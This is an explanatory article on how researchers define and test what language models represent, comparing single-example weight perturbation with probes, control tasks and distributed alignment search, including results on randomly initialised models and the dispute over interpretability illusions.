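# Perturbation-based definitions of representation in language models

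## What it means to say that a language model represents something

Perturbation-based definitions tie what a language model represents to how it learns. Under such a definition, a model represents a concept if corrupting one use of the concept also corrupts its other uses and leaves everything else mostly unchanged. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) test for this by briefly training a model on a single, deliberately wrong example and measuring which of its other predictions change.

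Some such test is needed because people explain what models do by saying what the models represent. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives a made-up example. A model reads "The doctor told the patient she was unwell. Who was unwell?" and answers that it was the patient. With "he" in place of "she", it answers that it was the doctor. A natural explanation is that the model represents the doctor as male, but nobody can check this without first settling what "represents" means. Harding notes that machine learning also has a much weaker usage, in which any internal state of a model counts as a "representation". In that sense even an untrained model is full of representations, so there is no need to test whether a model has them.

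### Some vocabulary

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words in a context. It processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or word pieces from a fixed list. A common word such as "duck" is usually one token, while "merrier" may take several.

Language models learn by predicting tokens. The GPT models predict the next word from the words before it, while BERT predicts masked words anywhere in a text from the words on both sides (Li, 2022, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*). Filling the gap in "A ___ quacks" requires masked prediction because the one informative word, "quacks", comes after the gap, and a next-word model could use only "A".

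The model passes the input tokens through a stack of layers before making a prediction. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Older methods gave every word one fixed list, so in Li's example, "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb had to share one list somewhere between the two senses. In current models, the hidden state depends on the surrounding words, so it differs from one "bear" to the next.

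Hidden states change with every sentence. The weights do not. They are the adjustable numbers, millions or billions of them, that determine how the model computes its hidden states and predictions, and they stay fixed until someone trains the model. Training proceeds by gradient steps. For a given example one computes a loss $L$, which is large when the prediction is bad, and its gradient, which gives for each weight the effect that a small change would have on the loss. A step then moves all the weights $w$ a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

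$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each step. Fine-tuning is further training of a model after its main training, usually on a large set of examples for a particular task. Single-example perturbation is fine-tuning on one wrong example for a few steps.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose a model gives "duck" a probability of 0.5 and "glam" a probability of 0.00005 in some sentence. The odds of "glam" against "duck" are then 1 to 10,000, and the log-odds are about −9.2. If training raises the odds to 1 to 100, the log-odds rise by about 4.6, to −4.6. "Duck" would still be 100 times as likely as "glam", so comparing the model's top answers would not reveal the hundredfold increase in the odds. When training on one sentence shifts the log-odds in another, the size of that shift is the transfer between them.

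### Three definitions and one duck

"Duck" can be a noun for an animal or a food, or a verb for lowering one's head. The claim that a model represents these as different senses could mean at least three things.

Under the decoding definition, a language model represents the sense of a word such as "duck" if an observer can determine the sense from the model's hidden states. To test this, one would collect sentences containing "duck", label each with its sense, record the hidden state at "duck" and train a probe, a small classifier, to predict the label from the hidden state. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the hidden states contain information about the sense. The weakness of this definition is that the model may never use that information. The hidden state at "duck" also contains information about neighbouring words, so a probe might succeed by detecting that "orange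 sauce" is nearby, whether or not that affects the model's predictions.

Under the intervention definition, part of a model's hidden state represents something only if changing that part affects the model's behaviour. For example, we would expect "crispy" or "delicious" to be likely completions of "She ordered the duck, and it was ___". Suppose we replace the part of the hidden state at "duck" that supposedly carries the word's sense with the same part from "A duck quacks", and keep the rest. If the model represents the sense there, its prediction should shift towards words that suit a live bird. This test requires finding the right part first, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is a popular method that uses training to find it.

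The perturbation definition involves changing a model's weights directly, rather than its hidden states. For example, we can fine-tune a model to fill the gap in "A ___ quacks" with "glam" instead of "duck". We then check where else "glam" has become more likely relative to "duck", using sentences that were not part of the training. In "The duck led her ducklings", the word refers to an animal again, while in "We had roast duck for dinner" it refers to food, and in "He had to duck under the beam" to an action.

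If the probability of "glam" rises only in the training sentence, the model has learned something about one string of words. If it rises equally wherever "duck" occurs, the model may well represent the word, but the test doesn't show that it represents separate senses. If it rises where "duck" means the animal but little where it means the food or the action, the change depends on the word's sense. If it rises everywhere, including in sentences unrelated to ducks, the training has only produced a general bias toward that token. Real results come in degrees, which is part of the test's appeal. For example, a model might distinguish the animal sharply from the action but only weakly from the food.

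Rozner and Shain base this test on the assumption that if a model represents an abstraction, then corrupting the abstraction should selectively affect other examples that involve it. The test uses selective spread as evidence of representation, but the converse does not automatically follow. A change might also spread because two sentences have words in common, or because two words share a token. The argument therefore depends heavily on controls, especially the untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights and so cannot have learned any concepts. If a supposed sign of word senses also appears in the untrained model, it is not evidence that the trained model represents them.

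### The tracer and the wrong example

Rozner and Shain describe their method as a kind of "tracer injection". A hydrologist can test whether two wells draw on the same water by putting dye in one and looking for colour in the other. "Glam" makes a good tracer because it is unlikely in almost any sentence about ducks, so a rise in its probability is easy to attribute to the training. Unlike dye, which leaves the rock unchanged, fine-tuning alters the weights through which the change spreads. It is therefore important to train only a little, and Rozner and Shain generally use between one and five gradient steps. They found that the model's behaviour can collapse with too many steps or too high a learning rate.

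They call the training item an adversarial example, which may mislead readers who know the term from computer security, where it usually means an input that an attacker has disguised to fool a trained model, such as a picture with a few altered pixels. "A duck quacks" is adversarial only because the experimenter deliberately gave it a wrong target, and the sentence itself is not disguised.

### Where the perturbation definition comes from

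Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, discussed networks in which a concept is a pattern of activity spread over many units. When such a network learns something new about one concept, the weight changes also affect what it has stored about other concepts with similar patterns. Hinton called this automatic generalization. He pointed out that many earlier demonstrations of it had worked because the experimenter chose suitably similar patterns for the concepts beforehand. Nobody chooses the patterns in a language model, so when a change to one concept spreads sensibly to others, that is evidence about what training has produced.

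Hinton reasoned that if two patterns are similar, changes to one will spread to the other. Rozner and Shain observe the spreading and infer that something is shared, without assuming that the patterns are similar. They propose to think of representations as "conduits for learning", so they do not have to assume that a concept has any particular shape in the hidden states. This is useful if some concepts have shapes that the usual methods cannot detect, but it also means that the test reveals less about how the model stores anything.

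Rozner and Shain cite the psychologist Roger Shepard for the same idea. In 1987 Shepard proposed a universal law of generalisation, meant to hold across species and kinds of perception. When an animal has learned that one stimulus has some property, its tendency to extend the property to another stimulus falls off with the distance $d$ between them in a psychological space, typically as

$$g(d) = e^{-kd}$$

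where $k$ sets how steep the fall is. Anyone who can measure generalisation can then run the law backwards and estimate how close two things are for the learner. The original law covered only the ideal case of one familiar stimulus and one new one, both of them points in a continuous space, according to *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference*, a later extension of the theory. Single-example perturbation has the same one-to-one form. It does without the space, though, and transfer is not a distance: training on sentence A may shift sentence B more than training on B shifts A, while a distance is the same in both directions.

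For language, the closest parallel is structural priming, people's tendency to repeat the structure of a sentence they have just heard or spoken. Branigan and Pickering (2017), in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*, argue that researchers can use priming to find out how speakers represent grammar without asking them to judge whether sentences are acceptable. If B affects the processing of A more than C does, they reason, then the representation underlying A is more like that of B than like that of C. Their classic example is an experiment by Bock (1986), in which participants repeated an active or a passive sentence and then described a picture of an unrelated event. They were more likely to produce a passive, such as "The church is being struck by lightning", after repeating "The referee was punched by one of the fans" than after repeating the active version.

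Alone, this result would prove little, because the two sentences might share something other than structure. Later experiments ruled out the alternatives one at a time. People produced more sentences like "The girl is handing a paintbrush to the man" even after "The secretary baked the cake for her boss", which lacks the word "to", so repetition of that word could not explain the effect. Rhythm could not explain it either, because "Susan brought a book to Stella" primed the paintbrush sentence, while "Susan brought a book to study", which has the same metre, did not. Single-example perturbation needs the same kind of comparison, between two items that match in everything except the property being tested.

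Other psychologists doubt that priming reveals as much as Branigan and Pickering hope. Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017), in *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, object that priming gives no direct view of representations. They argue that priming draws on implicit memory, which may differ from what people use while speaking or listening. Meyer (2017), in *Structural priming is not a Royal Road to representations*, also finds the proposal too optimistic about stored representations. In their reply, *Structural priming and the representation of language* (2017), Branigan and Pickering defend the method's versatility.

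Some of this carries over to language models. An experimenter can restore a model's original weights after every trial and test each pair of sentences from the same starting point, which is impossible with people. But a gradient step shows how a model would change, which may not be a guide to how it works when it isn't being trained. The two are related because fine-tuning changes the same weights the model uses to predict, but it could change them in ways that matter little for ordinary prediction.

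### Information, use and the possibility of error

Harding puts three conditions for representation that are widely accepted among philosophers into a form that researchers can test. The conditions concern a property, such as the sense of "duck", and the hidden states that a model produces at some point in its computation across all the inputs of a task. The information condition is that these hidden states bear information about the property. The use condition is that the model uses this information to perform the task. The misrepresentation condition is that a hidden state could, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly. Harding offers the conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and does not insist that they are strictly necessary and sufficient.

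A successful probe is enough to show that a hidden state carries information. To test whether the model uses that information, Harding would remove it, leave the rest of the hidden state as undisturbed as possible, and see whether performance gets worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" 99% and "are" 1%. Without information about number (singular or plural), it should give each about 50%. If it gave "was" 99% and "were" 1% instead, its performance might well have dropped, but the information about number would have survived.

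Harding's example of misrepresentation is a model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. One could test this by editing the hidden state so that it represents "waltzes" as a noun, then checking whether the classification improves.

*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) distinguishes information, in the sense of what one can learn from a thing's causal history, which is always true, from representation, which may be false. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire but cannot be mistaken about it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close counterparts of Harding's information and use conditions but rejects the third, that misrepresentation must be possible, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves and so do not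 belong among diagnostic criteria.

The decoding definition addresses only whether the information is present. The intervention definition addresses whether the model uses it, provided that the replacement changes nothing else. It can also address misrepresentation, when the replacement corrects an error and the output improves.

The perturbation definition fits the scheme less neatly. Harding's conditions apply to a component of a model, and single-example perturbation does not identify one. Selective transfer does imply information of a sort, since a change could not be limited to the animal ducks unless something in the model distinguished them from the others. It is also evidence that the model uses this distinction in learning, because the distinction affects which cases the change transfers to. But Harding's condition concerns use in performing a task, and inferring that from use in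 learning requires assuming that learning and prediction rely on the same distinctions.

The deliberately wrong example is not misrepresentation either, because a model that answers "glam" has learned a bad answer from an experimenter and has not mistaken a duck for anything. A model might misrepresent the duck in "The cook fed the duck" by processing the bird as a dish. Training on a sentence about roast duck should then change the model's response to this sentence more than training on "A duck quacks" does, and the model's predictions about what happens next should be wrong in a corresponding way. Rozner and Shain compare whole classes of sentences and do not look for individual errors of this kind.

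## Probes and trained interventions, and what they find in untrained models

Harding's information condition looks easy to test. A researcher trains a probe on a language model's hidden states, keeping the model's weights fixed, and measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $A$, adds a vector $b$, and turns the resulting scores, one per label, into probabilities:

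$$p(\text{label} \mid h) = \operatorname{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a larger probe with one or two layers between the hidden state and the label, so it can combine parts of the hidden state in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

A probe's high accuracy is hard to interpret because hidden states usually reveal which word the model has just read. A probe that can recover the word can memorise each word's usual part of speech, such as determiner for "the" and noun for "dog". Most English words have one usual part of speech, so this probe would score well even if the model did not represent nouns as a category. If the hidden states lose no information about the sentence, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

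### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can perform by memorising. They used the Penn Treebank, a corpus in which each word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word (a word type), they drew a tag at random and assigned it to every occurrence of that word, regardless of context. For example, every "dog" might be tagged as a preposition. They drew the tags at roughly their real frequencies, so that always guessing the most common tag would be about equally accurate for the real and random tags.

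Grammar is no help with these labels. A probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its arbitrary tag, and for words that never occurred in training it can only guess. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as the gap between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, using about 40,000 sentences. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

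| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP, one much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task the first three probes are practically tied. But the larger probes also learned more than 92% of the random tags, so their accuracy on real tags is little evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to at most a few dozen lowered its accuracy on the real task by a tenth of a point and nearly quadrupled its selectivity. The usual way to restrain a probe is dropout, which randomly switches off some of its inputs during training, but this did not reliably help.

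On a harder task, finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, the one-layer MLP did slightly better with random rules (93.0%) than with real grammar (92.3%). Under the random rules, each word type attached to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

Low selectivity shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task. Hewitt and Liang examined the probes' mistakes for signs of whether it had. The corpus tags "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a singular proper noun, but the MLP probe often tagged it as plural. The linear probe made this mistake less often. They guess that the MLP learned to detect "ends in -s" and "is a proper noun" separately and then combined them itself. If so, the plural tag came from the probe and is not evidence about ELMo.

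Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo with a network that kept ELMo's trained word vectors but had random weights in its context-mixing layers, so it had learned nothing from context. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on this network, against 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. Judged by accuracy, learning from context added almost nothing to ELMo's second layer. Selectivity differed more, at 20.6 for the random layers, 26.0 for ELMo's first layer and 31.4 for its second. They infer that probes on the random layers rely more on word identity, which is harder to read from ELMo's second layer.

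### Random networks keep their inputs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that some of its brain regions predicted the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar result for a BERT model with entirely random weights. It runs the model over 300 sentences from film reviews, averages the hidden states in each, and trains a probe that tells positive reviews from negative ones better than chance.

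A random network still sends different words to different hidden states, so their average presumably retains some record of whether a review contained "awful" or "superb", which the probe can learn to detect. A score well above chance may therefore be no higher than a random network would give. The paper proposes repeating the whole analysis on networks with the same architecture and random weights, and accepting only results that exceed the scores found there. Twenty such networks are enough for a significance test at the usual 5% level. When the paper applied this test to probing, some findings disappeared and others shrank substantially.

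Control tasks have critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the separate classifier with a prompt to the language model. This probe got 74.48% of randomly assigned part-of-speech tags right, 19.8 points less than on the real tags. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the paper by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that hidden states cannot contain random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. But a random tag is a function of the word, so a hidden state that identifies the word already contains what is needed to look up the tag.

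*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that is essentially a long memorised list scores badly even if it is accurate. The paper presents this as an advantage over selectivity, which depends on tuning the probe's size and training.

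Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcuts a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state is. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control at every layer in the main analysis. Their area under the curve was higher by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

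Testing Harding's use condition requires changing the hidden state and observing what happens to the output, which even a perfect control task does not do.

### How distributed alignment search works

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. It tests a hypothesis about how a model solves a task. The researcher must state the hypothesis as a small algorithm with named intermediate variables. In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues applied a version of DAS to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to answer "yes" if an amount lay between two limits, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and "no" otherwise. One hypothesis was that Alpaca works out two true-or-false variables, whether the amount is above the lower limit and whether it is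 below the upper limit, and answers "yes" if both are true.

The procedure goes like this:

1. Choose two inputs. Let the base input have limits of 1.30 and 8.55 and an amount of 3.50, so that both variables are true and the answer is "yes". Let the source input have limits of 4.00 and 8.00 and an amount of 2.00, so that "above the lower limit" is false and "below the upper limit" is true.
2. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base input if "above the lower limit" had its value from the source. One variable would now be false, so the answer would be "no".
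3. Run the model on both inputs and record the hidden states $h_b$ and $h_s$ at the same layer and at matching tokens.
4. Multiply both by a matrix $R$ that rotates them. A rotation loses nothing and only describes each hidden state along new axes. This matters because a variable may be spread over thousands of the original numbers.
5. Replace some of the rotated base coordinates with those of the source, rotate back, and let the model finish its computation from there.
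6. Adjust $R$ by gradient descent so that the model becomes more likely to give the algorithm's answer, here "no". Repeat with many pairs of inputs, leaving the model's own weights alone.

In symbols, the new hidden state is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big[(1-m)\circ R h_b + m \circ R h_s\big]$$

where $m$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks the coordinates to swap and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. When there is only one coordinate to swap, the method amounts to learning a single direction $a$ of length one, and the formula simplifies to

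$$h^{*} = h_b + (a \cdot h_s - a \cdot h_b)\,a$$

After training, the researcher makes the same kind of swap with new pairs. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In the original DAS, the researcher chooses how many coordinates to swap. Wu and colleagues' version, Boundless DAS, learns that number too. For Alpaca, $R$ alone had 16.8 million adjustable entries.

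Alpaca answered 85% of the price questions correctly. Interchange-intervention accuracy peaked at 86% for the algorithm with both limits and at 90% for one that represents only the lower-limit check as a separate variable. It peaked at 70% for a rival algorithm that works from the midpoint of the interval and at 72% for another that treats the interval as a single unit. Even a random rotation would give about 60% for these algorithms, which makes those figures less impressive.

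The learned rotations also carried over to new conditions. A rotation trained with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 reached 95% with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. Others worked almost as well when irrelevant text preceded the instruction, or when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no". A rotation that had only memorised its training pairs probably could not do this.

### The search in a random model

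Reviewers asked Wu and colleagues whether interchange-intervention accuracy was well calibrated, so the team ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA-7B model with random weights and the same architecture as Alpaca. This model got almost none of the price questions right. Interchange-intervention accuracy after Boundless DAS training ranged from 0% to 69%, depending on the token.

Always giving the more frequent answer would have scored 66%. At the best tokens, the swap made the random model output "yes" or "no", which it would not otherwise do, but it didn't make the model output the correct one. Wu and colleagues could make it output "dog" and "give" equally well. When they repeated their robustness checks with the rotation from the random model, accuracy fell to 0%, as it did in a second model with different random weights. They concluded that the structure had arisen by chance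 and that very large models might be more prone to such chance structure.

Later papers cite this result in stronger terms. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) write in *CausalGym* that a variant of DAS had "substantial causal effect" on a randomly initialised model, and Rozner and Shain quote the sentence in their case against DAS. A trained swap can steer a random network towards chosen words, but 69% against a baseline of 66% is no evidence that the search found a price comparison where none existed, and the robustness checks detected what it did find. *CausalGym* itself provides better evidence that DAS finds too much.

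### CausalGym

*CausalGym* is a set of 29 grammatical tasks for comparing methods of this kind. Each task consists of pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in one feature and need different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" is followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". The experimenter runs a model on one beginning, replaces the hidden state's component along a single direction $a$ with the component from the other beginning, and measures how far the prediction moves towards the other beginning's next word.

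The measure is a log odds-ratio, and Rozner and Shain's measure of transfer follows the same pattern. With $b$ as the base sentence, $s$ as the source, $y_b$ and $y_s$ as the words they call for, and $p^{*}$ as the model's probabilities after the swap, the effect is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(y_b \mid b)}{p(y_s \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p^{*}(y_s \mid b, s)}{p^{*}(y_b \mid b, s)}\right)$$

A swap that has no effect scores 0. Arora and colleagues took the score at the best position in the sentence for each layer, then averaged these scores over layers and tasks. They trained on 400 pairs per task and tested on another 100. They used models from the Pythia family, which share training data and differ in size.

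The methods differ only in how they choose $a$. DAS searches for the direction that makes the source's word most probable after a swap. For the probing method, Arora and colleagues trained a linear probe to tell the two classes apart and used its weights as the direction. Difference-in-means subtracts the average hidden state of one class from that of the other.

Only DAS trains on the model's output, which could give it an unfair advantage. Arora and colleagues therefore adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. For example, if the model should predict "he" after some sentences and "she" after others, the control task replaces these words with "dog" and "give". The two classes of sentences stay the same, but nothing in the model should link them to the new words. Selectivity is the effect on the original words minus the effect on the arbitrary ones.

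| Pythia size (weights) | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity | Difference-in-means, selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
| 1.4 billion | 9.58 | 3.48 | 2.99 | 4.08 | 3.21 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

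DAS had by far the largest effects. In the model with 1 billion weights, its average effect of 10.74 corresponds to multiplying the odds by more than 40,000, and the probe's 3.66 to multiplying them by about 40. But subtracting the control removed most of the DAS effect, and the probe was more selective in models with 160 million weights or more.

The results differ because the probe and difference-in-means use only the two classes of sentences, while DAS also trains on the output words. Changing "he" and "she" to "dog" and "give" therefore leaves the first two methods' directions unchanged, but DAS, when retrained on the new words, finds a direction that produces those too. Arora and colleagues infer that access to the output during training accounts for much of DAS's advantage.

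Rozner and Shain go further, citing the appendix of *CausalGym* to say that DAS is on average less selective than methods that do not optimise for the effect, even difference-in-means. The paper's main results are more favourable to DAS. It is less selective than difference-in-means only in models with 1.4 billion weights or more, and at every size it is more selective than the two methods that ignore the class labels, principal component analysis and k-means clustering. Its selectivity is also well above zero at every size, so it does find something specific to the real words.

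Arora and colleagues also followed the 1-billion-weight model through training on two of the tasks, one of which used filler-gap sentences. DAS found an effect at every stage, including in the model with its initial random weights, which cannot have learned any grammar. A large DAS effect is therefore poor evidence that a model has a mechanism. However, the words that mattered most at each layer were largely the same under DAS and the probe, so the pattern of effects may still help to locate a mechanism that exists.

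### A map from any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a linear map, so DAS can find a variable only if the model stores it along straight directions in the space of hidden states. The idea behind the method, known as causal abstraction, does not require this. It asks only for some reversible translation between hidden states and the variables of an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the translation, the search will succeed for almost any algorithm. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

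- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that would produce it.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

Given these assumptions, for any algorithm that solves the task, there is a reversible map under which swapping the algorithm's variables always has the predicted effect on the network. The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, which are the swaps researchers make in practice.

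The rough idea is that a hidden state identifies its input, and the input determines the value of every variable in the algorithm, so a complicated enough map can recover those values from the hidden state. When a swap should change the answer, the same map can supply a hidden state that produces the new answer, since the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The network never has to compute any of the variables. Sutter and colleagues also argue that a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, almost certainly meets the second assumption at initialisation if one ignores rounding. The same property lets probes succeed on random networks.

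The proof shows that such a map exists, but not whether it can be learned from a limited number of examples. Its fifth assumption also excludes models that cannot do the task. Sutter and colleagues examined both issues experimentally, replacing the rotation with a reversible neural network that they could make more powerful by adding layers.

Their first task was hierarchical equality. The network is given four items and has to say whether the first two and the last two are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both pairs differ. With the most powerful map, interchange-intervention accuracy exceeded 80% in a small network with random weights. In the trained network, rotations worked well at the first layer and much less well at the third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps, though it had looked like evidence of where the network keeps its intermediate results. Accuracy for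 one hypothesis, that the network copies its first item and uses it later, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their non-linear map.

The second task, indirect object identification, was run on real language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the two names reappear in the same order or in reverse. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest models cannot do the task even after full training.

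These figures do not apply to ordinary DAS, which uses a linear map. The 410-million-parameter model became able to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. The linear map's score rose with this ability and approached 100% only at the end of training, while an eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly 100% throughout. On this task, then, restricting the map to be linear gave a sensible result for the untrained model.

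### Too much freedom or too little

The dilemma in the paper's title follows from this. A linear search will miss any concepts that a model stores in a non-linear way, as several studies suggest some models do. But if researchers allow any reversible map, they can find whatever algorithm they look for. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow between these extremes. They note that researchers had the same argument about the size of probes and never settled it.

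Rozner and Shain argue that even linear DAS has enough freedom to produce effects in untrained models, but too little to find non-linear structure in trained ones. Their evidence for the first claim comes mainly from *CausalGym*, and Sutter and colleagues' experiment with names is evidence against it. The results may conflict partly because the two papers measure effects differently. *CausalGym* reports any shift in the log-odds, however small, while interchange-intervention accuracy counts only swaps that change the final answer.

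Defenders of DAS can reply that a learned map should have to work on cases unlike those it was trained on. Wu and colleagues' map for the random LLaMA model failed every such check. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy with their non-linear map was low when the test sentences contained names absent from training, and they suggest that generalisation should be crucial in judging these methods. Requiring generalisation would rule out the crudest overfitting, but it would not show that an explanation is the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that a high score for one algorithm does not preclude a high score for an incompatible one.

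### The dispute over illusions

In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda raised a different objection, arguing that DAS can create "interpretability illusions", in which a swap changes the output through a part of the network that is normally inactive. They illustrated this with a tiny network that copies a number $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is their sum, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit affects the output in normal use, since the first has a weight of zero and the second is always zero.

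Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, the hidden state changes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is a perfect result under interchange-intervention accuracy, yet the third unit, which normally determines the output, has not changed. The swap has used a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second unit, which is normally off.

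Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks distribute information. They also object to the test that Makelov and colleagues used to detect illusions. The test splits the swapped direction into a part that has no effect through the next set of weights and a part that does, then repeats the swap with only the second part. If the effect mostly disappears, the original result counts as an illusion. Wu and colleagues applied the test to the third unit, which both sides accept as the right answer. The output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the correct explanation.

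This counterexample is weaker than it looks because the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the second part of the direction shorter than length one. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that Makelov's code rescales this part to length one, and that doing so would make the drop even larger. But in this network rescaling removes the drop, because the hidden state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5 again. Rescaling also removes the drop for the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider illusory, so with rescaling the test cannot distinguish the two directions in a network this small.

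Wu and colleagues have a stronger argument about the experiments with real models. Makelov and colleagues looked for the position of a name in GPT-2's MLP layers, where interchange-intervention accuracy was never above 4.2%. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that DAS had found nothing, so there was no illusion to explain. The evidence for an illusion came from a different measure, based on the gap between the model's scores for the two names, which can change a great deal without affecting the answer. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a drop of about 50%, although the model still prefers the same name. Results from single-example perturbation need similar caution because they are also given as shifts in log-odds.

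In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of two landmarks, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues say they would not endorse this design, because a direction trained on so little data is bound to overfit and may not work for any other fact. They still called the criticism extremely valuable, and Geiger, one of Wu's colleagues, became a co-author of the version that Makelov and colleagues published in 2024.

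*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the related problem that interventions can put a model into states it would never reach by itself. The paper compares natural hidden states with those produced by DAS, by adding an average difference between classes, and by sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into many separate features. In each case the altered states were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural states were from each other. This happened even with interventions that changed the model's behaviour as intended, so a high score does not show that the model was in a normal state.

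The copying network shows that unnatural states can be a problem but aren't always. Its natural states all have the form $(x, 0, x)$, so $(3, 2, 1)$ is unnatural. Swapping only the third unit, which is the correct intervention, gives $(1, 0, 5)$, which no input produces either, but this is harmless because the output ignores the first unit. To tell whether an unnatural state matters, researchers have to know what the rest of the network does with it, and in a large model that is usually what they are trying to find out.

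### What the training is told

This argument is hard to settle because probes and DAS test hypotheses in the same way. The researcher supplies labelled examples that express a hypothesis, trains a map to fit them, and judges the hypothesis by how well the map does on further examples of the same kind. A probe learns from the correct tag for each word, and DAS learns from the correct output for each swap. Rozner and Shain argue that such methods are trained on the same measure later used to evaluate them, so they may recover the researcher's hypothesis rather than anything the model represents. Control tasks and random networks help to estimate how much of a score comes from the map, but they don't remove the need to train one.

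Single-example perturbation does not involve fitting a map. When the experimenter trains a model to complete "A ___ quacks" with "glam", nothing in the training indicates that "The duck led her ducklings" belongs with this sentence and that "We had roast duck for dinner" does not. The experimenter uses the sense labels only afterwards, to check whether the change spread further within a sense than between senses. Rozner and Shain therefore call the method unsupervised. If a model with random weights did show such a pattern, fitting to the labels could not explain it. They report that transfer in untrained models is close to chance.

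The advantage comes from the limited information in the training example, not from training fewer numbers. Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, and a large model has far more weights than the 16.8 million entries in Wu and colleagues' rotation. But one sentence about a duck cannot specify a division between three senses of the word, whereas the 400 pairs used to find each direction in *CausalGym* are meant to specify a division between two classes.

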